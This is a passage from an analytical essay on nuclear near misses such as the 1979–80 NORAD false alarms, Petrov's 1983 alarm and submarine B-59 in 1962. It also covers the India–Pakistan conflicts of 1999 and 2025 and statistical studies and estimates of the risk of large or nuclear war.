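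The most famous part of the story probably happened on a different night. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report first about 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dated this to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. Hart and Goldwater's timeline fits Kimball's date, since the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

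At least four more things would have had to go wrong for the November alarm to start a war. The officers would have had to overlook the lack of satellite and radar data confirming an attack, the threat assessment conference to judge the attack real, and a missile attack conference with Carter to make the same mistake. Carter would then have had to order a launch before any warhead landed.

Congress's auditors took a harsher view of NORAD than Brown did. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes a computer upgrade that was five years behind schedule, under divided management, and based on machines that the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had imposed on NORAD even though they were inadequate for its work. NORAD had postponed 49 specific warning requirements because it lacked computing capacity. After the alarm, it built a separate test site for $16 million so that nobody would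 need to test software on the live system. This was a sensible repair, but it did not prevent the chip failure the following June.

Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote secretly to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, remarked that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces reacting to a false alarm and raise their own alert. A Pentagon official replied that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

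### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* recounts that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at a bunker near Moscow when the early-warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov had a hunch that the alarm was false and reported it as such to his superiors. The usual explanation is that a satellite mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust.

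Popular accounts often go much further. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) states that only an officer's doubts kept the Soviet Union from launching its missiles. This is probably wrong, because it assumes Soviet forces were ready to fire on a satellite warning alone. The Soviet Union had planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. In the 1980s it was developing the ability to launch while an attack was still arriving, but even then it expected to wait until nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory.

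Petrov also had no authority to launch anything. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and three higher command centres, those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, had to assess it too. Even if all of them had believed it, Soviet procedures before a detonation allowed at most a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate but did not launch missiles. For the alarm to start a war, Petrov and all three centres would have had to misjudge it, and the leadership would have had to abandon its own plan by launching before anything had exploded.

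Petrov still did something valuable. The designers were proud that computers made the assessment without human judgement, so it took courage to insist that the computer was wrong. If he had confirmed the alarm, Soviet forces might have gone on higher alert, and American intelligence might have noticed, in a year when each side was already suspicious of the other. A declassified American review, which The World quotes, concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations "on a hair trigger" in 1983. The review is evidence that the period was dangerous, but not that Petrov's alarm nearly caused a launch.

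### Losing control in a crisis

The alarms of 1979 and 1983 came while the superpowers were at peace, though relations were poor. In a crisis, governments move weapons closer to the enemy, and junior commanders have to interpret the other side's actions, sometimes without being able to reach leaders in their capitals. Each side may also mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

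The most famous example is the Soviet submarine B-59, one of four diesel submarines that left for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The US Navy was hunting them but did not know about the torpedoes (Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). American ships dropped practice depth charges to signal the submarines to surface. On board, the heat was already extreme and equipment was breaking down. On the night of 27 October, B-59 had to surface because its batteries were exhausted.

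The National Security Archive (2022) published the only known public account by Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard and gave the account in 1997. He described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the submarine, searchlights, cannon fire and destroyers cutting across its path. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, was blinded and could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov said only that Savitsky could have ordered an emergency dive and then, believing that he was at war, used his weapons. Arkhipov did not describe his own part in preventing this, and he used the word "nuclear" only when referring to a newspaper headline.

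Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, gave a more alarming version in 2012. He said Savitsky thought the war had begun, called for an urgent dive and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get down quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, called the captain back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

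Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept unit on B-59, gave a different account, which appears in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). He said Savitsky threatened to fire while the submarine was still under water, then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and a political officer, and decided to surface. Neither account includes the formal vote, described in some popular retellings, in which Arkhipov refused his consent. Ketov was on another submarine, and Orlov did not witness the exchange on the tower.

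The witnesses agree that the captain came close to using the torpedo, and Arkhipov's guarded account is consistent with that, but how close is uncertain. In Ketov's version, the order still had to reach the torpedo officer, and the crew had to carry it out with a working weapon. For catastrophic war to follow, Kennedy would then have had to respond with nuclear weapons, and both governments would have had to fail to stop the exchange. Moscow and Washington could influence only these last two steps, because neither knew what was happening on the submarine.

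### Attacking a rival before it has the bomb

A state that expects a rival to get nuclear weapons may decide to fight before the rival has them. Waltz argued that nuclear weapons removed an old motive for war by making states secure, but they can create a new motive before a rival's arsenal is ready. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before the first Chinese test in 1964. In 1969, during a border conflict with China, Soviet officials sounded out foreign governments about how they would react to a similar strike, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union carried one out.

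Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. None of these attacks led to a war between great powers. Some of the states involved were also bitter enemies for other reasons and might have fought even without a nuclear programme, so the fighting cannot be attributed entirely to nuclear weapons.

This danger is greatest when a new nuclear state has only a few weapons that an enemy could destroy. It should fade once the state has a secure second-strike capability, but it returns whenever another country starts a nuclear programme. The cases that matter most for catastrophic war are those where the target is a great power or has one as an ally, and the Chinese case is the closest historical example.

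### Fighting behind the nuclear shield

Having nuclear weapons may make a state bolder. In 1965, the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the stability-instability paradox. According to this paradox, smaller wars between nuclear states become more likely when all-out nuclear war is well deterred, because each side is confident that the other will not escalate.

Suppose a limited attack would win something worth *G*, cost *K* in ordinary fighting, and carry a chance *s* of escalating to a nuclear war that costs *L*. It pays if

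*G* > *K* + *s* × *L*

If both sides are sure that no one would ever start a nuclear war, *s* is close to zero and *L* hardly matters, so the attacker can decide much as it would have before 1945. If *s* is noticeably above zero, Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" deters small attacks as well as large ones.

The political scientist S. Paul Kapur argued that South Asia fits neither pattern. Pakistan has weaker conventional forces than India, so it would struggle if India answered a limited Pakistani attack with a large invasion. A real risk of escalation helps Pakistan because it discourages that invasion and draws in worried foreign governments. On this view, a weaker state that wants to change a border can benefit from a fairly high *s*, provided its stronger enemy fears escalation more than it does.

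Nuclear weapons could make limited wars more frequent and still reduce the risk of a catastrophic one. If limited wars became three times as frequent but each was only a tenth as likely to grow into a catastrophe, the total risk would fall. The danger is that leaders misjudge the chance that a limited war will escalate, especially if surviving earlier crises leads them to think escalation is easier to control than it is.

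India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year, Pakistani soldiers, many of them posing as local militants, had occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. A small group of generals led by the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, planned the operation. How much they told the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, is still disputed. The generals expected India to accept the loss, or other countries to intervene before India could retake the posts.

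India discovered the intrusion in May 1999 and fought uphill for about two months, with heavy artillery and air strikes. Its government ordered pilots not to cross the dividing line, which kept the war small but made it deadlier for Indian soldiers. On 4 July Sharif flew to Washington, where President Clinton pressed him to withdraw, and he agreed. More than a thousand soldiers probably died in the fighting.

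Bruce Riedel, an aide to Clinton who attended the meeting, wrote that American intelligence had seen signs that Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons for possible use, and that Sharif seemed not to know. Musharraf denied this in his memoirs, writing that Pakistan's nuclear capability was not yet operational. If Musharraf was right, Kargil was further from nuclear war than American officials believed. Even on Riedel's account, nuclear war would still have required India to widen the war across the border, Pakistan's army to face a defeat it could not accept, and someone in Pakistan to order a nuclear strike.

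The fighting in May 2025 went much further. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Its defence ministry called the attack measured and non-escalatory and said India had avoided military facilities. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, though the two governments disagree about how many, and both sides then used drones and missiles.

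By 10 May India was bombing Pakistani air bases. One of them, Nur Khan, is close to the capital and to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan fired back at Indian bases. Its military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls the nuclear arsenal, but the defence minister said no meeting had taken place. The two sides stopped fighting that day. President Trump announced the ceasefire and claimed credit for it. India's foreign secretary said Pakistan's director of military operations had telephoned his Indian counterpart.

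No public evidence shows that India or Pakistan prepared to use nuclear weapons in 2025. Before using them, either country's leaders would normally have had to keep expanding their targets and then decide that defeat, or the loss of their arsenal, was imminent. But Pakistan might have mistaken a strike on its Nur Khan air base for the start of an attack on its nuclear command, and could then have skipped several of the usual steps toward nuclear use. In 1999 Indian pilots stayed on their own side of the Line of Control, while in 2025 India hit bases deep inside Pakistan. Nuclear deterrence did not stop the two countries from widening the fighting, even though both had more nuclear weapons than in 1999. It may have helped them end the fighting after four days.

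These two conflicts fit the paradox. But India and Pakistan had fought three wars before either tested a nuclear weapon, and two cases are too few to show whether nuclear rivals generally fight more small wars.

### What near misses prove

Brown thought the alarm of November 1979 was reassuring on the whole. He told Carter that people at every level had acted responsibly and that the system corrected errors before they could become dangerous. After the alarms of June 1980, Hart and Goldwater likewise thought the United States had never been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the false data from the machines. On this optimistic reading, each near miss is a successful test of a safeguard, so a long list of near misses should increase confidence in the safeguards.

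The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that this confuses a good outcome with good control. Some crises ended well because of things no one had planned, or because people did not follow their orders or procedures. If Ketov's account is accurate, a signalling officer who happened to be blocking a stairway helped prevent a nuclear launch in 1962. Arkhipov's presence was partly chance too, since he could be on only one of the four submarines. In October 1979, the duty officer should technically have brought Brzezinski and Brown into the call about Oregon, as Odom noted that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). Calling them might have done no harm, but the alarm stayed at a lower level than the rules required.

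Optimists can answer that discretion is a safeguard, since armed forces choose experienced officers so that they can recognise a situation the rules don't fit. That fairly describes Petrov, whose job was to assess the alarm. It is less convincing for B-59, where the captain responsible for the torpedo panicked. A government also can't count on the next officer making the same choice.

Pelopidas also thinks that secrecy makes the past look safer than it was. The submarine commanders tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost 40 years, and left it out of the report they drafted for Moscow in December 1962. False warnings at NORAD during the Cuban crisis stayed almost unknown for many years. The public learned of the alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 soon afterwards, but a third, on 28 May, stayed secret until the Archive published a declassified memo in 2012. Much less is known about China, India,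 Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Some of the hidden cases may be harmless, but officials have more reason to conceal a failure than a success.

The four cases differ in how well they support each side. The November 1979 alarm fits the optimists' account best, because separate sensors contradicted the false display and officers used them as the designers had intended. The 1983 alarm also fits that account if we include the command centres above Petrov. The B-59 incident is much harder to explain as a safeguard that worked. The fighting between India and Pakistan depended mainly on political choices, so it is better evidence of how far leaders will go than of how reliable their equipment is.

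Governments also learned from these episodes, though unevenly. NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980. After June, it stopped testing its communication lines with messages formatted like attack warnings, and Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, in most circumstances, he should check NORAD's warnings against sensor data before alerting the bombers. Such changes reduce the chance of the same accident recurring, but Brown warned Carter that an unrelated fault might someday cause another false alert.

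Kennedy and Bundy managed the Cuban crisis together but gave very different estimates of how dangerous it had been. Kennedy put the chance that the Soviets would go to war at between one in three and even. Bundy, 26 years later, put the risk at no more than one in a hundred. Scouras thinks the torpedo incident aboard the submarine B-59 could support either estimate, depending on how likely the captain was to fire and what would have followed. Neither man knew about the incident when he made his estimate, and Scouras doubts that anyone can tell whether knowing would have changed their minds.

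## What the record of wars since 1945 shows

Kennedy and Bundy were judging the danger of a single crisis. Statisticians have instead counted the wars that happened and checked whether large ones became rarer after 1945. If they did, the bomb is only one of several possible causes.

### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, studied the wars between 1820 and 1945 and thought that two simple rules described them. One rule covers timing. The chance that a new war begins is the same every year, however long the world has been at peace, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The other covers size. Above some minimum, the probability that a war kills *x* people follows a power law:

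Pr(*x*) ∝ *x*^(−α)

Under a power law, wars that kill at least 100,000 people are rarer than those that kill at least 10,000 by some factor, and wars that kill at least a million are rarer again by the same factor. There is no typical size, and a single war can kill more people than dozens of earlier small wars combined.

Richardson's rules never change. If they are right, the peace since 1945 was a lucky stretch, and the yearly chance of a very large war is the same now as in 1900.

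In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested the model on 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The data come from the Correlates of War project, a standard dataset that includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the timing was consistent with Richardson's constant rate. The power law, with α = 1.53, fitted the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. At that value, wars above a given death toll are about 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that toll. Battle deaths exclude most civilian deaths, so the dataset records 16.6 million deaths for the Second World War.

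When α is below 2, the average size of a war never stabilizes as the sample grows, because sooner or later a war is large enough to raise the average again. A few decades of smaller wars are therefore weak evidence that anything has changed.

### How unusual the long peace is

Clauset calls a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the deadliest quarter of wars. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and ten of those began after 1913. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

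He simulated alternative histories to find out whether chance could produce that difference. He kept the real starting dates and gave each war a size picked at random from the sizes of the 95 real wars. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a period of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars. About 11% contained a period as violent as 1914–1939. The model also implies a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

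The 62% counts a quiet period anywhere in the 181 years, but people who think the 1940s changed something, whether through the bomb or in another way, are interested in one particular period. Large wars began about once every seven and a half years over the whole record. If that rate had been constant, the chance of five or fewer starting in a 64-year period chosen in advance would be about 15%. That fits the view that nothing changed much less well than the 62% does, although few statisticians would rule out luck at 15%.

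Clauset concludes that any change in the underlying risk of large wars cannot have been dramatic, and that the record is still too short to distinguish a modest change from luck. If large wars continue at the slow postwar rate, the difference will take about 100 more years to become statistically clear. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

### Studies that find a break around 1950

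Other researchers look for change points, dates at which the distribution of war sizes shifts. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, put wars in order of their starting dates and had an algorithm cut the list into segments. Each segment has a cost, which is higher when a single distribution describes its wars badly. The algorithm chooses the cuts that minimise

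sum of the segments' costs + penalty for the number of cuts

Without the penalty, it would treat every fluctuation as a new era.

Fagan and colleagues first tested methods on artificial data in which they had planted a single break. Most of the methods got the number of breaks wrong. They chose a method that does not assume a power law or any other fixed distribution, ran it with two penalties, and put most trust in breaks that appeared with both.

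The analysis found two breaks in the full Correlates of War data, which include civil wars: one just before the First World War and another just after the Second. Other versions of the data also showed possible breaks in the 1830s and in 1994. Wars between non-state groups showed no break, which is some reassurance that the method does not find breaks everywhere.

Research on wars between states alone supports the same conclusion. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) reports that Cunen and colleagues identified possible breaks at 1950 and 1965. Nils Lid Hjort, a member of that team, had earlier used a method that allowed only one break and found that 1965 was the most likely year.

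These results are easier to reconcile with Clauset's than they seem. Clauset assumes a constant risk and rejects that assumption only if it makes the record very unlikely. With just 24 large wars, few records would be unlikely enough. A change-point search looks for the best place to divide the data, without favoring constant risk. Fagan and colleagues also had data on far more wars because they included civil wars, which are about three times as numerous as wars between states. More data make a real shift easier to detect, but a shift in civil wars may have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Clauset left civil wars out because they have different causes. Including them cannot fully explain the different results, though, because Cunen and colleagues found their breaks without them.

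The evidence for a decline in large wars also depends on whether deaths are divided by world population. Van Weezel examined 570 civil and interstate wars from 1816 to 2007. For each possible turning point, he estimated the probability that larger wars made up a smaller share of all wars afterwards. With raw death counts, the average probability never rose above 37%. When he divided deaths by world population, the average passed 66%, his threshold for calling a decline likely. The most likely turning point was then 1947.

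Dividing war deaths by population measures an average person's risk of dying in a war. Clauset objects that the population has grown so much in 200 years that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. Both measures are legitimate, but the threshold of 50 million deaths is a fixed number, so raw counts bear more directly on catastrophic war. Van Weezel found no convincing decline in the raw counts and no sign that wars have become worse.

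Even if there was a real break around 1950, it may have returned the world to something like the nineteenth century, which was fairly quiet without nuclear weapons. Fagan and colleagues found breaks in the raw data on either side of the two world wars, so the exception may be the violence between 1910 and 1950 rather than the peace that followed.

### The record since 2003

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has killed far more than 26,625 soldiers, so it counts as a large war. That brings the total to at least six in the 87 years from 1940 to 2026, or about one every 14 or 15 years. The slow postwar pace has continued, but the record is still too short to settle the argument. The invasion also shows that having nuclear weapons does not keep a state out of large wars, since Russia started this one against a country that had none.

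Nuclear states have also kept confronting each other. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists militarised crises between India and Pakistan since the Kargil war of 1999, in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. Chinese and Indian soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley in 2020, and at least 20 Indians died. All of these confrontations were far below Clauset's threshold for a large war.

### Comparing pairs of states

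A break in the record of wars around 1950 fits the view that nuclear weapons kept the peace. It also fits Mueller's explanation, that the memory of the Second World War was the main cause, or an explanation based on the founding of the United Nations. A break in 1965 would fit the nuclear explanation better, because the Soviet Union probably acquired a survivable retaliatory force around that time. A break in 1994 fits the end of the Cold War and has no obvious connection with nuclear weapons.

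World totals can also hide what happened among the great powers. Clauset suggests that Europe may have become more peaceful while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, leaving the overall rate about the same.

Political scientists compare pairs of states, called dyads, to separate the effect of nuclear weapons from everything else that changed after 1945. They check whether two nuclear states fight each other less than other pairs do, and each dyad counts as one observation per year, a dyad-year. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) gives the totals for 1954 to 2010. It scores conflict by how far each dispute escalated and how many people died. A year without a dispute scores 0.

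| States with nuclear weapons | Dyads | Dyad-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |
| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |

Nuclear states tend to be powerful and to have dangerous enemies, which is often why they built the weapons. Most of the world's dyads resemble Tanzania and Turkey, which have nothing to fight about. The 25-fold difference between these averages therefore can't be taken at face value as the effect of nuclear weapons. Of the 44 nuclear dyads, 25 had no conflict throughout the period, but that is weak evidence that the weapons prevent war, because some of these dyads, such as Britain and France, are allies who were unlikely to fight anyway. Any estimate of the bomb's effect depends on how the researcher adjusts for such differences.

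### The figure of 2.7 million

In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) found that the odds of war fall when both states have nuclear weapons and rise when only one does. His estimates strongly favored Waltz's view on major war, implying that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight one. He also found that nuclear weapons allow more risk-taking in smaller disputes, as the stability-instability paradox predicts.

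Bell and Miller (2015) rejected that figure in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*. They were able to reproduce the original results because the journal required authors to deposit their data and code. In an earlier article about the work, they attributed the enormous effect to a computational error (Bell and Miller 2013).

The figure of 2.7 million should have looked suspicious anyway. If two hostile states without nuclear weapons go to war once a century on average, a pair 2.7 million times less likely to go to war would do so once in 270 million years. Nobody could establish a rate that low from about a thousand dyad-years. The Kargil war also killed more than 1,000 people, the usual threshold for a war, so two nuclear states had already fought one by 1999.

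Using methods they considered more appropriate, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. These pairs also did not have significantly more small conflicts, once the analysis accounted for how much each pair had fought before both had nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller point out that nuclear states have other reasons not to fight. Most are far apart, and, as Mueller argued, a conventional war between great powers would be very destructive.

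Nuclear weapons could prevent half of all wars between nuclear states without the effect showing clearly in the data, because wars are rare and few pairs of states both have the weapons. A finding that war between nuclear states is "not significantly less likely" therefore doesn't show that it is equally likely. Bell and Miller themselves allow that nuclear weapons may deter particular kinds of war, such as wars of conquest.

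### Whether the bomb deters or emboldens

Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, though not more war, between two states when only one had nuclear weapons. They think this happens because a new nuclear state widens its interests and gets into disputes with countries it had not fought before. They found little evidence of states using the bomb for protection while attacking a stronger enemy.

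A reanalysis, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023), disputes this. It traces the result to putting every pair of states into one regression, which treats India and Pakistan as comparable with pairs that have no quarrel, once the model has adjusted for a list of measured factors. With methods that allow for differences those factors miss, the emboldening effect was no longer robust. The deterrent effect remained robust, with other states less likely to target nuclear states in military disputes. This is better evidence for deterrence than the discredited figure of 2.7 million, but such disputes include threats and shows of force, so the effect may or may not carry over to world wars.

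Beardsley and Asal (2009) found a similar result in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, which covers all the international crises between 1945 and 2000. Opponents of nuclear states were more restrained about using violence, but crises were about as frequent as before. States still trying to build the bomb were more prone to crises, which fits the idea that rivals are tempted to act before the weapons are ready.

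Other studies examine conflict among states that already have the bomb. If the stability-instability paradox is right, two such states should have more small conflicts when each can retaliate against a nuclear strike. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, a draft paper by Kroenig and Trager (2015), models this argument mathematically. In their model, when one side could destroy the other's arsenal in a first strike, both expect a conventional war to turn nuclear, so neither starts one.

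Kroenig and Trager tested this on 624 observations from 1950 to 1992, each covering one pair of states in one year. They called a pair stable if each state could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Stable pairs had a military dispute in 10% of years and unstable pairs in 4%. After adjusting for distance, trade and other factors, they report that stability raised the probability of a dispute by 952%, from 0.05% to 0.5% a year. The absolute increase is small, and both estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for stable pairs runs from almost zero to 3.4%.

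The result held when Kroenig and Trager removed the United States and the Soviet Union, and India and Pakistan, so the most famous rivalries don't fully explain it. But the ability to reach an enemy's homeland is a weak measure of second-strike capability, because an attacker might destroy the missiles or bombers before they could be used. States that expect trouble also have more reason to build long-range weapons. Kroenig and Trager tried to correct for this, but they had no variable that would cleanly separate the effect of having the weapons from the effect of expecting trouble.

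Researchers may disagree partly because they count different things as conflict. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) included indirect conflicts, in which states fight through others instead of facing each other, and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to have them. If nuclear rivals move their fighting to other countries, counting only direct clashes will make them seem more peaceful than they are.

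### Building a comparison that never existed

Historians can study a single rivalry in much more detail, but they too have to imagine it without nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith give the example of India's restraint during the Kargil war. S. Paul Kapur cites the Indian army chief, who said the government wanted international support. Another political scientist, Sumit Ganguly, thinks India held back mainly because Pakistan had the bomb. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the available evidence can settle the disagreement.

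Their alternative is the synthetic control method, which economists developed for cases where no good comparison exists. To estimate how India and Pakistan would have behaved without a nuclear Pakistan, the researcher takes dyads that did not both go nuclear and finds the mixture that best matches the conflict between India and Pakistan before Pakistan had the bomb. The same mixture then serves as the estimate for later years. If *Y* is the real conflict score in a given year, and *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are the scores of the other dyads, the estimated effect in that year is

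*Y* − (*w*₁ × *Y*₁ + *w*₂ × *Y*₂ + …)

The weights *w* add up to one and stay fixed. Bailo and Goldsmith chose them using 21 predictors, including distance, trade, alliances and military strength, and applied the method to three rivalries.

**India and Pakistan.** The synthetic dyad is 56.5% Egypt and Israel, 32.4% Greece and Turkey, and 10.6% Nicaragua and Costa Rica, with a trace of Chile and Argentina. It tracks the real dyad reasonably well until 1990, the year Bailo and Goldsmith treat Pakistan as becoming a nuclear state. After that, conflict between India and Pakistan jumps while the synthetic score barely changes, as the paradox predicts.

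The jump has other explanations. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979, and India and Pakistan might not have been as quiet after 1990 even if neither had gone nuclear. An insurgency in Kashmir began in the late 1980s, just before the date that is supposed to mark the bomb's effect.

The conflict score gives its highest fatality rating to any conflict with at least 1,000 deaths, a limitation that matters even more for catastrophic war. Kargil therefore gets the same rating as the much larger war of 1971. India and Pakistan may have moved from occasional big wars to frequent small ones, and the score would count that as an increase in conflict.

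For China and India, the synthetic dyad combines Nicaragua and Costa Rica, Greece and Turkey, and Honduras and El Salvador. Bailo and Goldsmith date India's nuclear capability to 1988, and both the real and the synthetic scores stay close to zero after that year. They had expected little conflict because they thought neither government cared enough about the border to risk much for it. The Galwan fight, ten years after their data end, weakens that reading a little.

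**North Korea and the United States.** After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, conflict was lower than the synthetic estimate. The paradox predicts the opposite for a weak but determined state facing a strong one. This case is the least informative of the three because the data cover only four years after the test, and North Korea did not convincingly show that it could put a warhead on a missile until 2013.

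One of the three rivalries therefore fits the paradox, and it is the one scholars already had in mind when they discussed it. The results count against a general rule that nuclear weapons increase small conflicts. They also give little support to the idea that nuclear weapons reduce them, since none of the three rivalries shows a clear and lasting fall in conflict that could be attributed to the bomb.

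### How much a few cases can show

The 44 pairs of nuclear-armed countries involve only about ten countries, so they are far from 44 independent tests. For example, when relations between Washington and Moscow improved in the late 1980s, their allies' relations improved too. Adding more years of data on the same pairs also provides less evidence than the same number of independent observations would.

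Wars between great powers are rarer still. The only possible case since 1945 is the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other from 1950 to 1953, before China had the bomb. Whether it counts depends on whether China was already a great power.

How to interpret that number depends on how often one would have expected such wars without nuclear weapons. Clauset's model implies a war on the scale of the Second World War about once in 161 years. At that rate, the chance of none in the 81 years since 1945 is about 60%. If nuclear weapons had made such wars ten times rarer, the chance would be about 95%. That is only 1.6 times as high, so someone who began with even odds between no effect and a tenfold reduction should now put about 61% on the reduction.

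Someone who expects a world war every 30 years, based on 1914 and 1939, should be far more impressed by the absence of one since 1945. At that rate, the chance of 81 years without a world war is about 7%, compared with 76% if something had made such wars ten times rarer. The peace would then be strong evidence that something changed, but it would fit Mueller's explanation as well as Waltz's.

The record is more useful against extreme claims. The fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999 and in May 2025 refutes the claim that nuclear states never fight each other. It also shows that *N*, the chance that a war turns nuclear, is not close to one when the war is small and both governments want to keep it small. There are no cases from which to estimate *N* for a war between nuclear-armed great powers.

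## How large the yearly risk of nuclear war is, and whether it must add up to war

With no past cases to count, the main evidence on the yearly risk of nuclear war is the 81 years since Nagasaki, in which no war turned nuclear. If the yearly risk had been a constant *p*, the chance of a run that long would be

(1 − *p*)^81

If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 1%, the chance of getting this far without one would be 44%, so it would have taken little luck. At 3%, the chance would be about 8%. At 3.6%, it would be 5%, the level at which statisticians usually reject an assumption, so the record is strong evidence only against yearly risks above roughly 3.6%. It is much less useful for telling small risks apart. A yearly risk of 0.1% would produce the same record 92% of the time, only about twice as often as a risk of 1%.

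The 3.6% is also an average, so the risk could have been higher in a few especially dangerous years. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the total risk in the 66 years after 1955. Even Kennedy's high estimate for that crisis is compatible with 81 years without nuclear war if most other years were far safer.

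### Who is left to study the record

Even the 3.6% bound may be too low because of observer selection: only people who survived can study the record of survival. Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, compares survivors to the winners of a coin-flipping contest, who can learn little from winning about the coin or their own skill.

How much the bias matters depends on how many people a nuclear war would kill. Suppose a war at some point since 1945 would have left a fraction *s* of the people who would otherwise be alive today to ask about the risk. Write *q* for (1 − *p*)^81, the chance of no war. Counting people across all the ways history could have gone, the share who look back on a quiet record is

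*q* / [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *s*]

If nuclear war killed everyone, *s* would be zero and the share would be 100% at any level of risk, so the quiet record would be no evidence about the risk. The 5% cut-off would rise from a yearly risk of 3.6% to about 4.4% if war killed half of humanity, and to about 6.3% if it killed nine people in ten.

So observer selection invalidates the bound only if nuclear war would kill nearly everyone. Ruhl thinks the objection is weak because many nuclear wars would probably not cause extinction. Philosophers still dispute whether counting people across possible histories is the right way to reason.

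### Hellman's chain

Counting the years without nuclear war gives 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, the same weight as 1995. Engineers try to learn more from such records by studying partial failures, which Hellman illustrates with Concorde. Its tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate on slower jets, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. Yet the aircraft looked safer than any other airliner because it had no fatal crashes before July 2000. In the crash that month, a tyre burst and a fuel tank ruptured, as had happened several times before, but this time the fuel caught fire and the aircraft came down.

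Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, divides the path to nuclear war over Cuba into four steps in the same way: an event that could start a crisis, a crisis, the use of a nuclear weapon, and full-scale war. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), from the news site Phys.org, gives his numbers. He found three possible starting events in about 50 years, or 6% a year. They were the American missiles in Turkey, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and plans for missile defence in eastern Europe. He put the chance that such an event leads to a major crisis at 33%, and the chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use at between 10% and 50%. Multiplying these gives

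6% × 33% × (10% to 50%) = 0.2% to 1% a year

Hellman estimated the risk of full-scale war at 0.02% to 0.5% a year, which implies a further probability of 10% to 50% for the last step. He thinks this understates the total risk because it covers only one way deterrence could fail.

The first two steps together give 2% a year, which is just one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years. Listing more starting events would not change that figure, because a smaller share of them would have led to the crisis. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how close that crisis came to nuclear use. With Bundy's one in a hundred in place of Hellman's 10% to 50%, the yearly risk of nuclear use would be 0.02%.

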